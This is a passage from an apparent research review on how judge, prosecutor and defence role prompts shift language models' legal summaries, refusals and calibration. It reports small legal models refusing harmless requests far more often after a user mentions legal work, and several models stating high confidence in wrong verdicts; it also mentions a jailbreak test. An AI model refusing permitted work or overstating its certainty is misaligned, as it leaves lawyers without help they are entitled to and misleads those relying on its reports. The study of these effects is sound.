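Experiments on people show what researchers might look for in a direct test of models. In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2012) randomly assigned students to act as interns for the prosecution or the defence in a theft case. The defendant, Hans H., was accused of taking €5,200 from his employer's safe. A technician was "at least 95%" certain he had seen Hans hurry out of the office at about 7:15 pm, and Hans had repaid a large loan the day after the money vanished. But a manager saw him at 8 pm at a school 45 to 50 minutes away.

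Participants read the evidence, spent 20 minutes outlining a pleading for their side, and then predicted the ruling. By that point they had nothing to gain from favouring their side, because they knew the pleading could not influence the decision, and in the first two experiments only an accurate prediction earned them extra money. Engel and Glöckner had shown the same material to four judges at a German regional court, three of whom would have convicted.

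| Experiment | Participants | Reason to be accurate | Predicted conviction: prosecution side | Predicted conviction: defence side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149 | €5 for a correct prediction | 64% | 50% |
| 2 | 92 | one-in-ten chance of €100 for a correct prediction | 56% | 40% |
| 3 | 29 | accuracy helps one's own side in a plea bargain | 46% | 37% |

The gap was about as large with the €100 prize as with €5, but each result is weaker evidence than their agreement suggests. The first gap was significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.039). The second was not (p = 0.07) until Engel and Glöckner excluded seven participants whose prediction differed from their own verdict. Across the three experiments, 81 of 136 people on the prosecution side predicted a conviction, compared with 61 of 134 on the defence side, a gap of 14 percentage points (two-sided p of about 0.02). Combining the experiments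 is only a rough check because their incentives differed.

In the third experiment, the participants also made settlement offers of between 0 and 100 daily fines. The prosecution side demanded at least 70 on average, while the defence side would accept at most 18. This difference was highly significant despite the small sample. Bargaining tactics may explain some of it, because the agreed fine was the midpoint of the two offers and each side could gain by making a more extreme offer.

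Engel and Glöckner also looked for the cause by having participants rate evidence before and after taking a side. Before reading the case, participants rated similar pieces of evidence in everyday stories, such as a bystander who was 95% sure they had seen a particular person bring flowers for a colleague. After the prediction, they rated the evidence in the theft case on the same scale, from −500 to 500. In the first experiment, people on the prosecution side lowered their ratings of evidence for innocence by 125 points, and people on the defence side lowered their ratings of evidence for guilt by 55. Both sides rated the evidence that helped them about the same as before.

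These shifts in ratings, rather than selective reading, accounted for the entire effect of the role on predictions. In the first two experiments, the slower half of participants showed no significant bias, although it is unclear whether extra thought removed the bias or unbiased people needed longer to decide.

In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) found a larger effect in a purely legal dispute. Working in groups of three, 391 students at two leading US law schools held mock Supreme Court arguments in an insider-trading case, with one student representing the government, one representing the defendant and one acting as a justice. Most had received their roles less than an hour earlier. Afterwards, 50% of the government's counsel predicted that the government would win, compared with 40% of the justices and 20% of the defendant's counsel.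 The gap between opposing counsel was 30 percentage points, give or take 11.

In the last two semesters, half the students first saw a reminder to answer as "a neutral, sober observer". Among students who got their roles in class, the gap between advocates was 26 points with the reminder and 31 points without it. Only 51 advocates saw the reminder, so the 26-point estimate has a margin of 26 points either way, and the experiment can't rule out a useful benefit. The reminder also didn't noticeably lower the students' certainty, which averaged a little over 70% on a scale from 50% to 100%.

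The Supreme Court never heard this case, so there was no ruling to check the predictions against. Spamann could still identify bias, because the government had only one true chance of winning and random assignment made the groups comparable. If the groups' predictions differed systematically, at least one group was wrong. Similarly, if a model gives different forecasts of the same ruling under prosecutor and defence prompts that both ask for a neutral forecast, at least one forecast is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

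It is uncertain whether models respond to roles as these students did. The students argued for their side before predicting the ruling, whereas a model can answer right after a one-line role prompt. *SLMJury* suggests that each extra token is another point at which the persona can affect the reasoning, so the effect may be stronger when the model reasons or drafts in character first. A closer equivalent of Engel and Glöckner's experiment would have a model draft a pleading for one side, then predict the ruling with the role removed.

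### Summaries of Swiss judgments under four prompts

The roles Cho and colleagues chose are the closest to those in the missing experiment. They took 200 German-language decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal law and half in private law. OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B, both released in December 2024, summarised each decision under four German prompts, producing 800 summaries per model. For comparison, each decision also had an expert-written summary on Swissblawg, a Swiss law blog.

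The next table gives the wording of each role in the paper's condensed English translation. In private-law cases, attorneys for the two parties replaced the prosecutor and the defence attorney.

| Role | How the prompt describes it | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|---|
| No role | no description | a summary of the judgment |
| Judge | "You are a judge and obliged to make an impartial decision" | the facts, then the legal arguments as syllogisms |
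| Prosecutor | "You are a prosecutor and must determine the truth", considering evidence for and against guilt | the facts, then the legal arguments as syllogisms |
| Defence attorney | "You are a defense attorney representing a client in a similar situation" to the defendant's | arguments that support the client, facts that support those arguments, and replies to likely counterarguments |
| Private-law attorney | "You are a lawyer representing a client in a similar position" to one of the parties | the same as for the defence attorney |

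The prompts differ in their instructions as well as their roles. The defence prompt includes an instruction to give arguments that help the client, so a one-sided summary may simply reflect that instruction. The no-role prompt specifies no particular structure. Among the criminal-law roles, the judge and prosecutor prompts are the best pair to compare because only they list the same steps. In private law, the two attorney prompts differ only in which party is the client.

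**Bias scores.** Cho and colleagues first checked whether the roles made a consistent difference, using only o1's summaries. OpenAI's o3-mini compared each summary with the blog's version, listed the legal points it lacked and gave it a bias score from 0 to 10. The judge summaries scored 6.48 on average. The other roles scored higher:

| Role | Difference from judge |
|---|---|
| Prosecutor | +0.15 |
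| Defence attorney | +0.48 |
| Plaintiff's attorney | +0.50 |
| Respondent's attorney | +0.57 |

All four differences are statistically significant, and repeated summaries under the same role received similar scores. The scores divide by office, with the judge and prosecutor on one side and the advocates on the other.

However, the differences are modest. After accounting for role and case, the remaining variation in scores has a standard deviation of 0.73, which is five times the prosecutor effect and one and a half times the defence effect. A score of 6.48 for an impartial judge also suggests that the scale mostly measures omissions, whether or not they favour anyone. The grading prompt described each summary as "tailored to support" a given stakeholder, which could have led o3-mini to rate the attorneys' summaries as more biased. The published comparison leaves out the no-role summaries,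 so it cannot show how any role changed the score from the baseline.

The main analysis used both models' summaries and measured more carefully which facts and arguments they included. Grading models listed the relevant facts in each decision and labelled each fact as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to the defence in criminal cases and to the plaintiff in private ones. They then checked which facts each summary included. The favourability score is the share of favourable facts that the summary includes minus the share of unfavourable ones. A summary that includes 7 of 10 favourable facts and 6 of 10 unfavourable ones scores +0.10. The grading models repeated the process for the court's legal reasoning.

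The advocates' summaries were longer than the judge and no-role summaries but included a smaller share of the facts. The following table gives the average length of the summaries in criminal cases and how favourable they were to the defence, as rated by GPT-4o and a version of Llama that DeepSeek had retrained.

| Summary | Words (o1 / Llama) | Facts (GPT-4o / DeepSeek) | Reasoning (GPT-4o / DeepSeek) |
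|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 337 / 255 | +0.047 / +0.048 | −0.044 / −0.061 |
| Judge | 380 / 307 | +0.026 / +0.030 | −0.071 / −0.097 |
| Prosecutor | 425 / 319 | +0.001 / +0.019 | −0.093 / −0.105 |
| Defence attorney | 670 / 363 | +0.012 / +0.041 | −0.025 / −0.036 |
| Law blog (human) | 467 | +0.012 / +0.041 | −0.037 / −0.062 |

On facts, the defence summaries favoured the defence only slightly more than the prosecutor summaries did, by 0.011 according to one grader and 0.022 according to the other. These differences are small compared with the standard deviations across combinations of models, which range from 0.013 to 0.082. The defence summaries were no more one-sided than the human blog. The summaries written without a role favoured the defence most, so leaving out the role did not make them neutral, at least on this measure.

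The gap between the defence and prosecutor prompts was wider for legal reasoning, at about 0.07 in both graders' scores. This is the clearest role effect in the table, and we would expect it from the instructions, because only the defence prompt contained an instruction to make arguments that help the client.

The judge and prosecutor prompts avoid most of this problem. The prosecutor summaries were less favourable to the defence on all four measures, by between 0.008 and 0.025. The consistent direction suggests that the role may have a real effect, but the four results are not independent because the graders scored the same summaries. An effect of this size would be one or two facts in a hundred. The prompt "You are a prosecutor" alone, without the duty to consider evidence of innocence, might have a larger effect.

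The private-law results are less clear. GPT-4o rated the plaintiff's attorney summaries as slightly favourable to the plaintiff on facts (+0.022), but the DeepSeek grader rated them as slightly unfavourable (−0.019).

Three annotators with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten of the cases, five criminal and five private. They found a much stronger contrast between roles than the automated scores showed. In the criminal cases, they judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. The annotators may have been reacting to tone, order and rebuttals, which the favourability score doesn't capture.

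Five criminal cases are a small sample, and the annotators' agreement on favourability was only moderate in criminal law and fair in private law. Their agreement on how well a summary covered the key facts was 0.61, where 1 is perfect. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.22 to 0.90, so the sample is too small to confirm that they agreed at all.

The study measures which content a model selects for a summary, not whether the summary is accurate, and a one-sided summary can be accurate in every sentence. The models did not have to decide cases or predict rulings, and the text they summarised already contained the court's decision. The court had also recorded only facts that were undisputed or proven. The results therefore don't show whether a defence prompt would lead to more acquittals, but they are a reason not to base a decision on a summary written for one side.

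Cho and colleagues suggest that removing the role from the prompt may not be enough, because a model with access to earlier conversations could infer that the user is, for example, a prosecutor and adjust its summaries accordingly. They did not test this.

### Whether models judge like lay people or lawyers

The effect of a "judge" prompt may depend on whether a model's legal judgments already resemble those of lawyers or ordinary people. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, examined whether models can estimate what ordinary people consider reasonable, as courts often must. In *Leonard v. Pepsico*, for example, a US judge concluded that no reasonable person would take a television advertisement offering a fighter jet for Pepsi points as a serious offer.

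Arbel repeated three published experiments on negligence, consent and contracts with models in place of people, collecting nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Each decision came from a fresh session with a randomly chosen version of the scenario, so the model could not adjust its answer to match its others. A comparison of legal roles also needs a separate session for each answer, because a model that answers as judge and then as prosecutor in one conversation may adjust the second answer to fit the first.

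The models reproduced several patterns in lay judgment that differ from legal doctrine. For example, they judged hidden contract fees to be more enforceable than fair, as human participants did. Their judgments about contracts were closer to those of ordinary consumers than to those of elite legal professionals.

This closeness to lay opinion is useful to someone who wants to know how consumers understand a contract clause, but it could mislead someone who wants to know how a court will rule. Arbel also found that models were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at judging how much each factor matters. A "judge" persona might bring a model's answers closer to those of lawyers, which a direct test of legal roles could check.

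### Refusals when the user mentions a client or a court

A role can also affect whether the model answers at all. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four small models that a court or law firm can run on its own computers to keep case files confidential. They gave each model 1,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with and without an opening statement about the user. The requests covered violence, sex, illegal acts and similar subjects that come up in criminal cases.

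One opening began "I'm a defense lawyer" and mentioned a client. Another began "I am legal counsel working for a national supreme court". A third was a jailbreak, a prompt meant to switch off a model's safety rules. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on real court text.

| Model (year) | No opening | Defence lawyer | Supreme court | Jailbreak | Real judgments in English: none → supreme court |
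|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 7.3% | 11.1% | 13.2% | 27.5% | 18.8% → 69.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B (2026) | 10.7% | 15.2% | 21.8% | 9.3% | 0.5% → 0.1% |
| Apertus 8B (2025) | 5.6% | 14.3% | 12.2% | 9.5% | 1.4% → 3.9% |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | 2.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 0.2% → 0.2% |

Gemma and Apertus refused more often after an honest statement about the user's job than after an open attempt to remove the safety rules. None of the openings had much effect on Qwen3.

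The paper's headline figure is that legal openings multiply refusals by 2 to 20. Across all five subjects in English, the increase was smaller, between 1.4 and 2.6 times, for the three models that clearly reacted. The larger factors come from particular subjects or languages, often where refusals were very rare without the opening. The supreme-court opening raised Apertus's refusals from 1.4% to 25.1% in French, but only from 1.9% to 3.5% in German. In the paper's first version, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), Llama's refusals of English requests about sex rose from 1 in 200 to 15 in 200.

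In the test on real text, the models had to extract the key information from 1,652 paragraphs of facts from 200 Swiss criminal judgments. With the supreme-court opening, Llama refused more than two-thirds of the English paragraphs. In German, refusals rose only from 25.6% to 28.5%. Gemma, which had reacted strongly to the artificial requests, refused almost nothing. Offices that want to use a small model should therefore test it on their own documents and in their own language.

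Both legal openings describe the user and give the model no persona. The abstract of the first version appears to give the model a role, quoting one opening as "you are acting as an assistant of the national supreme court", but the methods section has the "I am" wording. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, models also sometimes declined to answer when the prompt gave them the wrong role.

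The legal authority in the opening may not be the cause of the refusals. Kucherenko and colleagues reworded the two legal openings and again got more refusals than without an opening, but every version mentioned law. They did not test a non-legal opening such as "I'm a gardener and need help with the following". They also did not test a prosecutor opening, so the results cannot show whether these models help one side of a criminal case more than the other.

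Refusals also complicate measuring accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 legal questions without a role and gets 70 right. With a role, it refuses 20 and gets 60 of the other 80 right. If refusals count as errors, accuracy falls from 70% to 60%. If refusals are excluded, accuracy rises to 75%, and the role appears to help.

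## Stated confidence and calibration on legal questions

No direct comparison of legal roles is available, so the evidence on how they affect calibration comes from experiments with personas on science questions and from tests of confidence on legal questions that kept the role fixed.

### Three ways to get a confidence figure

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. This works with any chatbot, but according to earlier research reviewed by Xu and colleagues, the usual prompt tends to produce figures between 80% and 100% whatever the question. The figure also depends on how the user asks for it. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested the effect of wording on four sets of factual questions. Stated confidence was more stable when the request for an answer was reworded (an average robustness score of 0.986) than when the request for confidence was reworded (0.913).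 Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less consistent than larger ones.

A second method uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible tokens as it generates text. If the answer is a letter, the probability of the token "C" can serve as the model's confidence in answer C. Many commercial services do not reveal these probabilities, and the most probable first token sometimes differs from the answer the model goes on to write. The method also suits multiple-choice exams better than legal memos, because no single token in a memo represents its conclusion.

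The third method is to ask the model the same question several times. If seven of ten answers find the defendant liable, the confidence is 70%. This method misses errors that the model repeats every time. Dahl and colleagues had this problem when they used contradictions between answers to detect false statements about US cases. GPT-4 tended to say that a case had ended with the Supreme Court's decision, although the Court often sends cases back to lower courts. Because the model gave the same wrong answer each time, there was no contradiction to detect.

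### Expert and lay personas on science questions

Xu and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all released in the first half of 2024, on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The questions were at high-school, college and expert level, and each prompt contained ten of them. The personas were an expert in the subject, a layman and a randomly chosen person.

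The study compares how much a model overestimates a persona's score with how much it overestimates its own. Suppose a model predicts that an expert will get nine of ten questions right, but it scores six when answering as an expert. Without a persona, it predicts seven and again scores six. It overestimates the expert by three questions and itself by one, so the difference is two.

All three models overestimated experts and underestimated laymen in this sense, though accuracy stayed about the same across personas. Llama and GPT-4o also underestimated the randomly chosen person, but Claude's estimates were fairly balanced.

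The wording of the prompts makes this result weaker evidence about role prompts. When the models answered questions, the prompt read "You are a" followed by the role. When they gave their confidence, the prompt described a third person, "A", as an expert or layman in the subject and asked how many questions A could answer. The models were therefore predicting someone else's score, and would reasonably expect an expert to do better than a layman. The result shows that a model's answers are less accurate than the expertise in its prompt would suggest, but it does not show that the model becomes more confident in its own answers when it plays an expert.

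A second experiment in the same paper, closer to a real role prompt, gave each model a race, gender and age and asked how many questions "you" could answer. Llama and Claude became underconfident under every persona, and more so as women than as men, although their answers barely changed. GPT-4o's confidence stayed close to its accuracy. (In one place the paper describes Asian personas as more confident than others, and in another as less confident.) So a persona can change a model's confidence in its answers without changing how often they are right, at least in some models from 2024.

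### Asking for confidence separately

Xu and colleagues propose a remedy called answer-free confidence estimation. The model sees ten questions and estimates how many it can answer correctly, without answering them. It gives its answers in response to a separate prompt. They hypothesize that when a model must also produce an answer, that task dominates the confidence estimate and the model defaults to a standard high figure, but they did not test this explanation.

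They report that the method cut GPT-4o's average ECE by 58% compared with the usual prompt, which asks for an answer and a confidence figure together. Their results by subject show a smaller reduction. The averages for GPT-4o and Claude appear to be swapped in the published table. The next table shows the averages recalculated from the nine combinations of subject and level.

| Method | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
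|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence together | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Several guesses, each with a probability | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Repeated samples | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Answer ten questions, then estimate the number right | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Estimate the number right without answering | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

On these figures, the separate prompt reduced ECE by 43% for GPT-4o and 58% for Claude. The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, because in both methods the model gives one estimate per ten questions. In that comparison, separating the estimate from the answers still helped all three models, though it helped GPT-4o least.

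Most of the improvement came on hard questions. On expert-level chemistry, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.49 with the usual prompt to 0.16 with the method. On easier questions, the method could make models underconfident: Llama's ECE on college biology, where it answered 90% correctly, rose from 0.01 to 0.17.

For legal work, the main drawback is that the method gives one figure for a batch of questions, so a lawyer cannot tell from "seven out of ten" which three answers to check. GPT-4o's average ECE was somewhat higher with batches of five questions (0.17) than with batches of ten (0.13), and the study did not test single questions.

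The study included no legal questions and no judge or prosecutor persona. One plausible hypothesis is that "You are a judge" would raise stated confidence because judges are associated with authority. But stated confidence may have little room to rise. In the Chinese exam experiment by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4 turbo's average confidence was already above 90%, and it barely changed when a judge or lawyer suggested the answer.

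### Confidence on US case law, from GPT-4 to GPT-6

Dahl and colleagues also measured calibration on their questions about US federal cases. Pooled expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 for PaLM 2, 0.10 for GPT-3.5, 0.19 for GPT-4 and 0.42 for Llama 2. Every model was overconfident, and calibration was worse for lower courts and for more complex questions, such as whether two cases agree. GPT-4 made the fewest errors but was less well calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that a more accurate model is not always better calibrated.

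Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested how models available in October 2026 handle a common problem in legal research, when none of the authorities at hand supports the point. The test adapts CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US court opinions that each cite an earlier case. The model must choose which of five statements gives that case's holding, the legal ruling for which the court cites it. Demir added a sixth option, "none of the listed holdings", and in 1,670 of the 5,314 items replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

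In a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna gave each answer with a confidence figure from 0 to 100. When none of the available holdings was correct, it still chose one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91. A lawyer who saw only that figure would have had little warning that the holding was wrong. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) across the pilot was 0.29.

The main study's prompts did not include a request for stated confidence, because people seldom make one in normal use. The study compared six ordinary language models with four "decision models", which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of text.

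| Model | Accuracy on the original test | Chose a holding when none was correct | Chose "none" when a holding was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Jev (decision model) | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
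| d1-ultra (decision model) | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions (decision model) | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |

The differences between model families are large. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna had similar accuracy on the original test, but when none of the holdings was correct, Claude chose one 14 percentage points more often than Luna. These are low-cost models running with little reasoning, so the ranking may not hold for the same developers' strongest models. The prompt contained no role, so the study cannot show whether "You are a judge" would make a model more or less likely to answer "none".

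A low rate of wrong choices can also come from abstaining too much. Before any special training, Qwen3 8B chose a wrong holding in 22% of the items that had no correct one, fewer than any model in the table. But it answered "none" in 58% of the items that had a correct holding, and its ECE was 0.50.

Demir then trained two versions of Qwen3 8B on 10,000 examples, one to imitate Jev's probabilities and the other on the correct answers. ECE fell to about 0.02 in both, but the first was 64% accurate and the second 75%. Training can therefore make a small model well calibrated on a narrow legal task even when it still gets more than a third of the answers wrong.

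### High-confidence errors in Indian contract law

In early 2026, John, Singh and Panachakel gave 60 contract disputes under Indian law to ChatGPT (GPT-5.2), Perplexity (Sonar) and Meta AI for their paper *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026). They used Meta AI through WhatsApp and did not know which model version it ran. The prompt told each system to act as a senior jurist and arbitrator with the rank of a judge on India's highest court, and to give a definitive verdict, the legal authority for it and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

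Their main measure, the high-confidence error rate, is the share of all cases that received a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or 10.

| System | Correct verdicts | Average confidence | Wrong verdicts | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 | High-confidence error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53 of 60 | 9.4 | 7 | 4 | 6.7% |
| Perplexity | 46 of 60 | 8.8 | 14 | 9 | 15.0% |
| Meta AI | 41 of 60 | 9.1 | 19 | 19 | 31.7% |

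Meta AI gave a confidence of at least 9 for every answer it got wrong, so a low score never marked an error. The systems did worst on the ten cases about specific performance, a court order to carry out a contract. A 2018 amendment had changed the law on this remedy. ChatGPT got seven of the ten right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. In one case, Perplexity invented a seven-day notice period, while the statute requires at least 30 days.

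The high-confidence error rate is useful for estimating risk, but it does not measure calibration, as John and colleagues acknowledge. It leaves out the confidence of correct answers and all errors with a score below 9. Suppose a model reports 9 out of 10 on each of 100 cases and gets 90 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, yet its high-confidence error rate is 10%. Another model that reports 8 out of 10 every time and gets only 40 right is badly overconfident, but its high-confidence error rate is zero.

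If a rating of 9 out of 10 means a 90% chance of being right, the published averages show that confidence exceeded accuracy by about 6 percentage points for ChatGPT, 11 for Perplexity and 23 for Meta AI. ChatGPT had the highest average confidence of the three but the smallest gap, because it was right more often. These gaps are only approximate because the prompt did not define the scale as a probability.

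The experiment also did not test the systems without a role. John and colleagues acknowledge that demanding a definitive conclusion from a top judge may have raised the systems' stated confidence. One case depended on whether the 2018 amendment applies to older contracts, after the Supreme Court had recalled its own 2022 ruling on that question. The researchers wanted the systems to flag the uncertainty, but their prompt required a definitive verdict. Meta AI answered as if the question were settled and reported a confidence of 10. Running the same 60 cases without the role, and then without the demand for a definitive verdict, would show how much each contributed.

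### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests whether a model answers when it does not know, using factual questions in six fields, including law. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In effect, the rate measures how often the model guesses when it cannot give the right answer.

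The firm published rates for leading models in two announcements, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

| Model | Reasoning effort | Date | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | October 2026 | 11% |
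| Gemini 4 Argon | high | October 2026 | 4% |

Gemini models guessed far less than the GPT and Claude models. Some of the difference may reflect the settings, since Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was only 4% at medium effort. The rates can also change quickly within a family. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. GPT-6.2 Astra later had a rate of 59%, but this may not mean the problem got worse, because the firm removed the easiest questions from the test in October.

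A model can have a low guessing rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so about 12% of its answers were wrong, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. A model that gets 40% right and guesses on a quarter of the rest would still give more wrong answers, on 15% of all questions.

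The guessing rate is calculated without the model's stated confidence, so it does not measure calibration. A model that answers all 100 questions, gets 80 right and reports 80% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated, yet its guessing rate is 100%. If it instead declines 19 of the 20 questions it missed and answers the other one wrong, the rate falls to 5%, even if it reports complete certainty in that wrong answer. The published rates also combine all six fields and were measured without legal personas, so they cannot be used to predict how a model would behave when prompted as a judge.

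### Confidence thresholds and abstention

A law office can accept a model's answers when their stated confidence is above a threshold and send the rest to a person. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) argues that a low expected calibration error (ECE) lets an organisation set principled thresholds, because the stated confidence then indicates the error rate.

The right confidence threshold for accepting an answer without review depends on how bad a mistake would be. If p is the probability that the answer is right, and a wrong answer is k times as bad as an unnecessary check, then accepting the answer has an expected loss of k × (1 − p). Sending it for review has an expected loss of p, since the check is unnecessary only if the answer was right. Accepting has the lower expected loss when p is greater than k ÷ (k + 1). That puts the threshold at 50% if an error and an unnecessary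 check are equally bad, 83% if an error is five times as bad, and 91% if it is ten times as bad.

Ordinary accuracy scores reward guessing, because a guess can earn a point and an abstention never does. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) therefore scores a wrong answer below an abstention, subtracting one point from its net score for each error. Guessing is then worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%, which would be a low standard for a citation in a court filing.

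In the pilot with GPT-6 Luna, Demir found that a confidence threshold of 0.90 greatly reduced wrong choices, even though the model was overconfident. This threshold worked because it was chosen using labelled data. A lawyer who assumed that 80% confidence meant 80% accuracy would have accepted many more errors.

A second model can check answers without relying on stated confidence. Demir accepted Gemini 3.8 Flash's answer only when pplx-decider chose the same option. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%, while unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. This tradeoff is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as harmful as an unnecessary review, which is probably true of most court filings.

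Thresholds work less well where the law is open to dispute. In the French court decisions studied in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, the expert annotators disagreed on a third of the items, but those items accounted for 10 of the 12 false positives among the 50 top-ranked predictions. The strictest threshold would have let these errors through.

### Why a threshold may not carry over to another role

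In the earlier invented example, a second role raised the model's confidence without changing its answers, so its accuracy stayed the same. But a lawyer who checked only answers below 80% confidence would no longer check 40 of the model's answers, 12 of which were wrong.

A confidence threshold can also fail when accuracy changes but confidence stays the same. In *SLMJury*, the "strict" persona lowered one small model grader's accuracy by 12 percentage points. If a role lowered a legal model's accuracy this much without lowering its confidence, the answers above the old threshold would contain more errors than the office had planned for.

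The remedy depends on whether the role changes how answers rank by confidence or only the overall level of confidence. In the invented example, the 40 answers with the lowest confidence are the same under both roles, so an office that always reviewed the least confident 40% would catch the same errors under either role. If the role leads the model to state higher confidence in some wrong answers than in right ones, this rule also fails, and the office needs a new test on labelled questions.

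Researchers can measure the order of a model's probabilities separately from their calibration. One such measure in Demir's study compares a random item that has no correct holding with a random item that has one. The decision models gave the first a higher probability of "none" between 73% and 89% of the time. A role that raised all these probabilities without reordering them could worsen calibration but would leave this measure unchanged.

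Another possible remedy is to ask for the confidence estimate in a separate prompt that doesn't assign a role. This would combine the method of Xu and colleagues with a no-role check, but nobody appears to have tested it on legal questions. If the separate prompt includes the prosecutor's answer, that answer's argumentative style might still influence the estimate.

Average confidence can hide the most important effect of an advocate's role, which is a shift in confidence from one verdict to the other. Suppose that a model without a role reports 78% confidence when it predicts a guilty verdict and 85% when it predicts an acquittal, and that a prosecutor prompt reverses the two figures. If the model predicts each outcome equally often, its average confidence stays the same. But if a person reviews every prediction made with less than 80% confidence, they will now review all the predicted acquittals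 and none of the predicted convictions. A test of legal roles should therefore report calibration separately for each predicted verdict.

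## Simulated trials with separate prosecutor, defence and judge models

A simulated trial splits a legal decision into separate calls to a language model, each with its own role prompt. One prompt tells a model to argue for the prosecution, another to argue for the defence, and a third to read both arguments and decide the case. The same model can play every role because each call contains only its own prompt and the text that the program passes to it.

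A one-sided role can be useful in a simulated trial because its argument goes to a judge, whereas a single model acting as defence lawyer gives the user a slanted answer. The test is whether the judge decides better with the argument than without it. Using a separate model call for each role also lets designers control what information each role sees. *LEGALWORLD* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) simulates Chinese civil litigation in which clients, lawyers and judges each see only the parts of the file that suit their role and the stage of the case.

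Any gain over a single answer may come from considering the case a second time rather than from the roles. The same applies to Jekyll & Hyde, the system that chose between answers with and without a persona.

### Judgment of Thought

Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Judgment-of-Thought Prompting*, proposed an early version for yes-or-no questions. The lawyer must argue that the answer is "true" and the prosecutor that it is "false", whatever the facts. The procedure has three rounds:

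1. Both advocates analyse the question and argue for their assigned answer. The judge picks the more convincing side, with no ties allowed, and explains to each advocate what worked and what did not.
2. The advocates respond to each other and to the judge's doubts, and the judge decides again.
3. The advocates sum up, and the judge gives the final decision.

GPT-4o played the judge, and the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo played both advocates. The tasks were puzzles about logic and language, not law. The next table compares this setup with GPT-4o working alone, prompted with whichever of four ordinary methods did best on each task.

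| Task | GPT-4o alone | Full method | No prosecutor | No lawyer | One round only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating true/false formulas | 91% | 98% | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| Judging cause and effect | 67% | 74% | 68% | 68% | 65% |
| Following directions | 68% | 88% | 72% | 65% | 87% |
| Working out who is lying | 54% | 90% | 69% | 64% | 87% |
| Spotting logical fallacies | 61% | 77% | 65% | 68% | 70% |
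| Resolving pronouns | 82% | 89% | 85% | 82% | 87% |

On the directions and lying tasks, removing either advocate eliminated most of the gain, while a single round of debate kept nearly all of it. Hearing both sides therefore seems to have mattered more than repeating the debate, except on the cause-and-effect and fallacy tasks.

The size of the gains is doubtful, however. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about who was lying, it scored 44% on yes-or-no questions, below the 50% expected from guessing, so something was probably wrong with that baseline. The full method also made nine calls per question, while the repeated-sampling baseline made three. With two small Claude models from 2024, the method scored 58% on the lying puzzles, compared with 57% for the best alternative.

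Park and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier form of debate, which scored 53% on the lying puzzles. The judge in that debate is weaker than the debaters. A strong judge can solve a puzzle itself while reading the arguments, so the comparison does not show that courtroom roles work better than ordinary debate.

### Three stages of defence in OBJECTION

Jeong and Lee applied a similar idea to criminal law in September 2026. Their system, OBJECTION, uses one model as both judge and defence lawyer. The judge's first opinion serves as the prosecution's case, in place of a separate prosecutor. The prompt for the final decision labels this opinion "Prosecution - Initial Judgment".

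The model first extracts four elements from the facts: who acted, who or what was affected, what the person did, and their state of mind. It then works through the three stages of criminal liability used in German and Korean law.

| Stage | Question for the judge | What the defence may argue |
|---|---|---|
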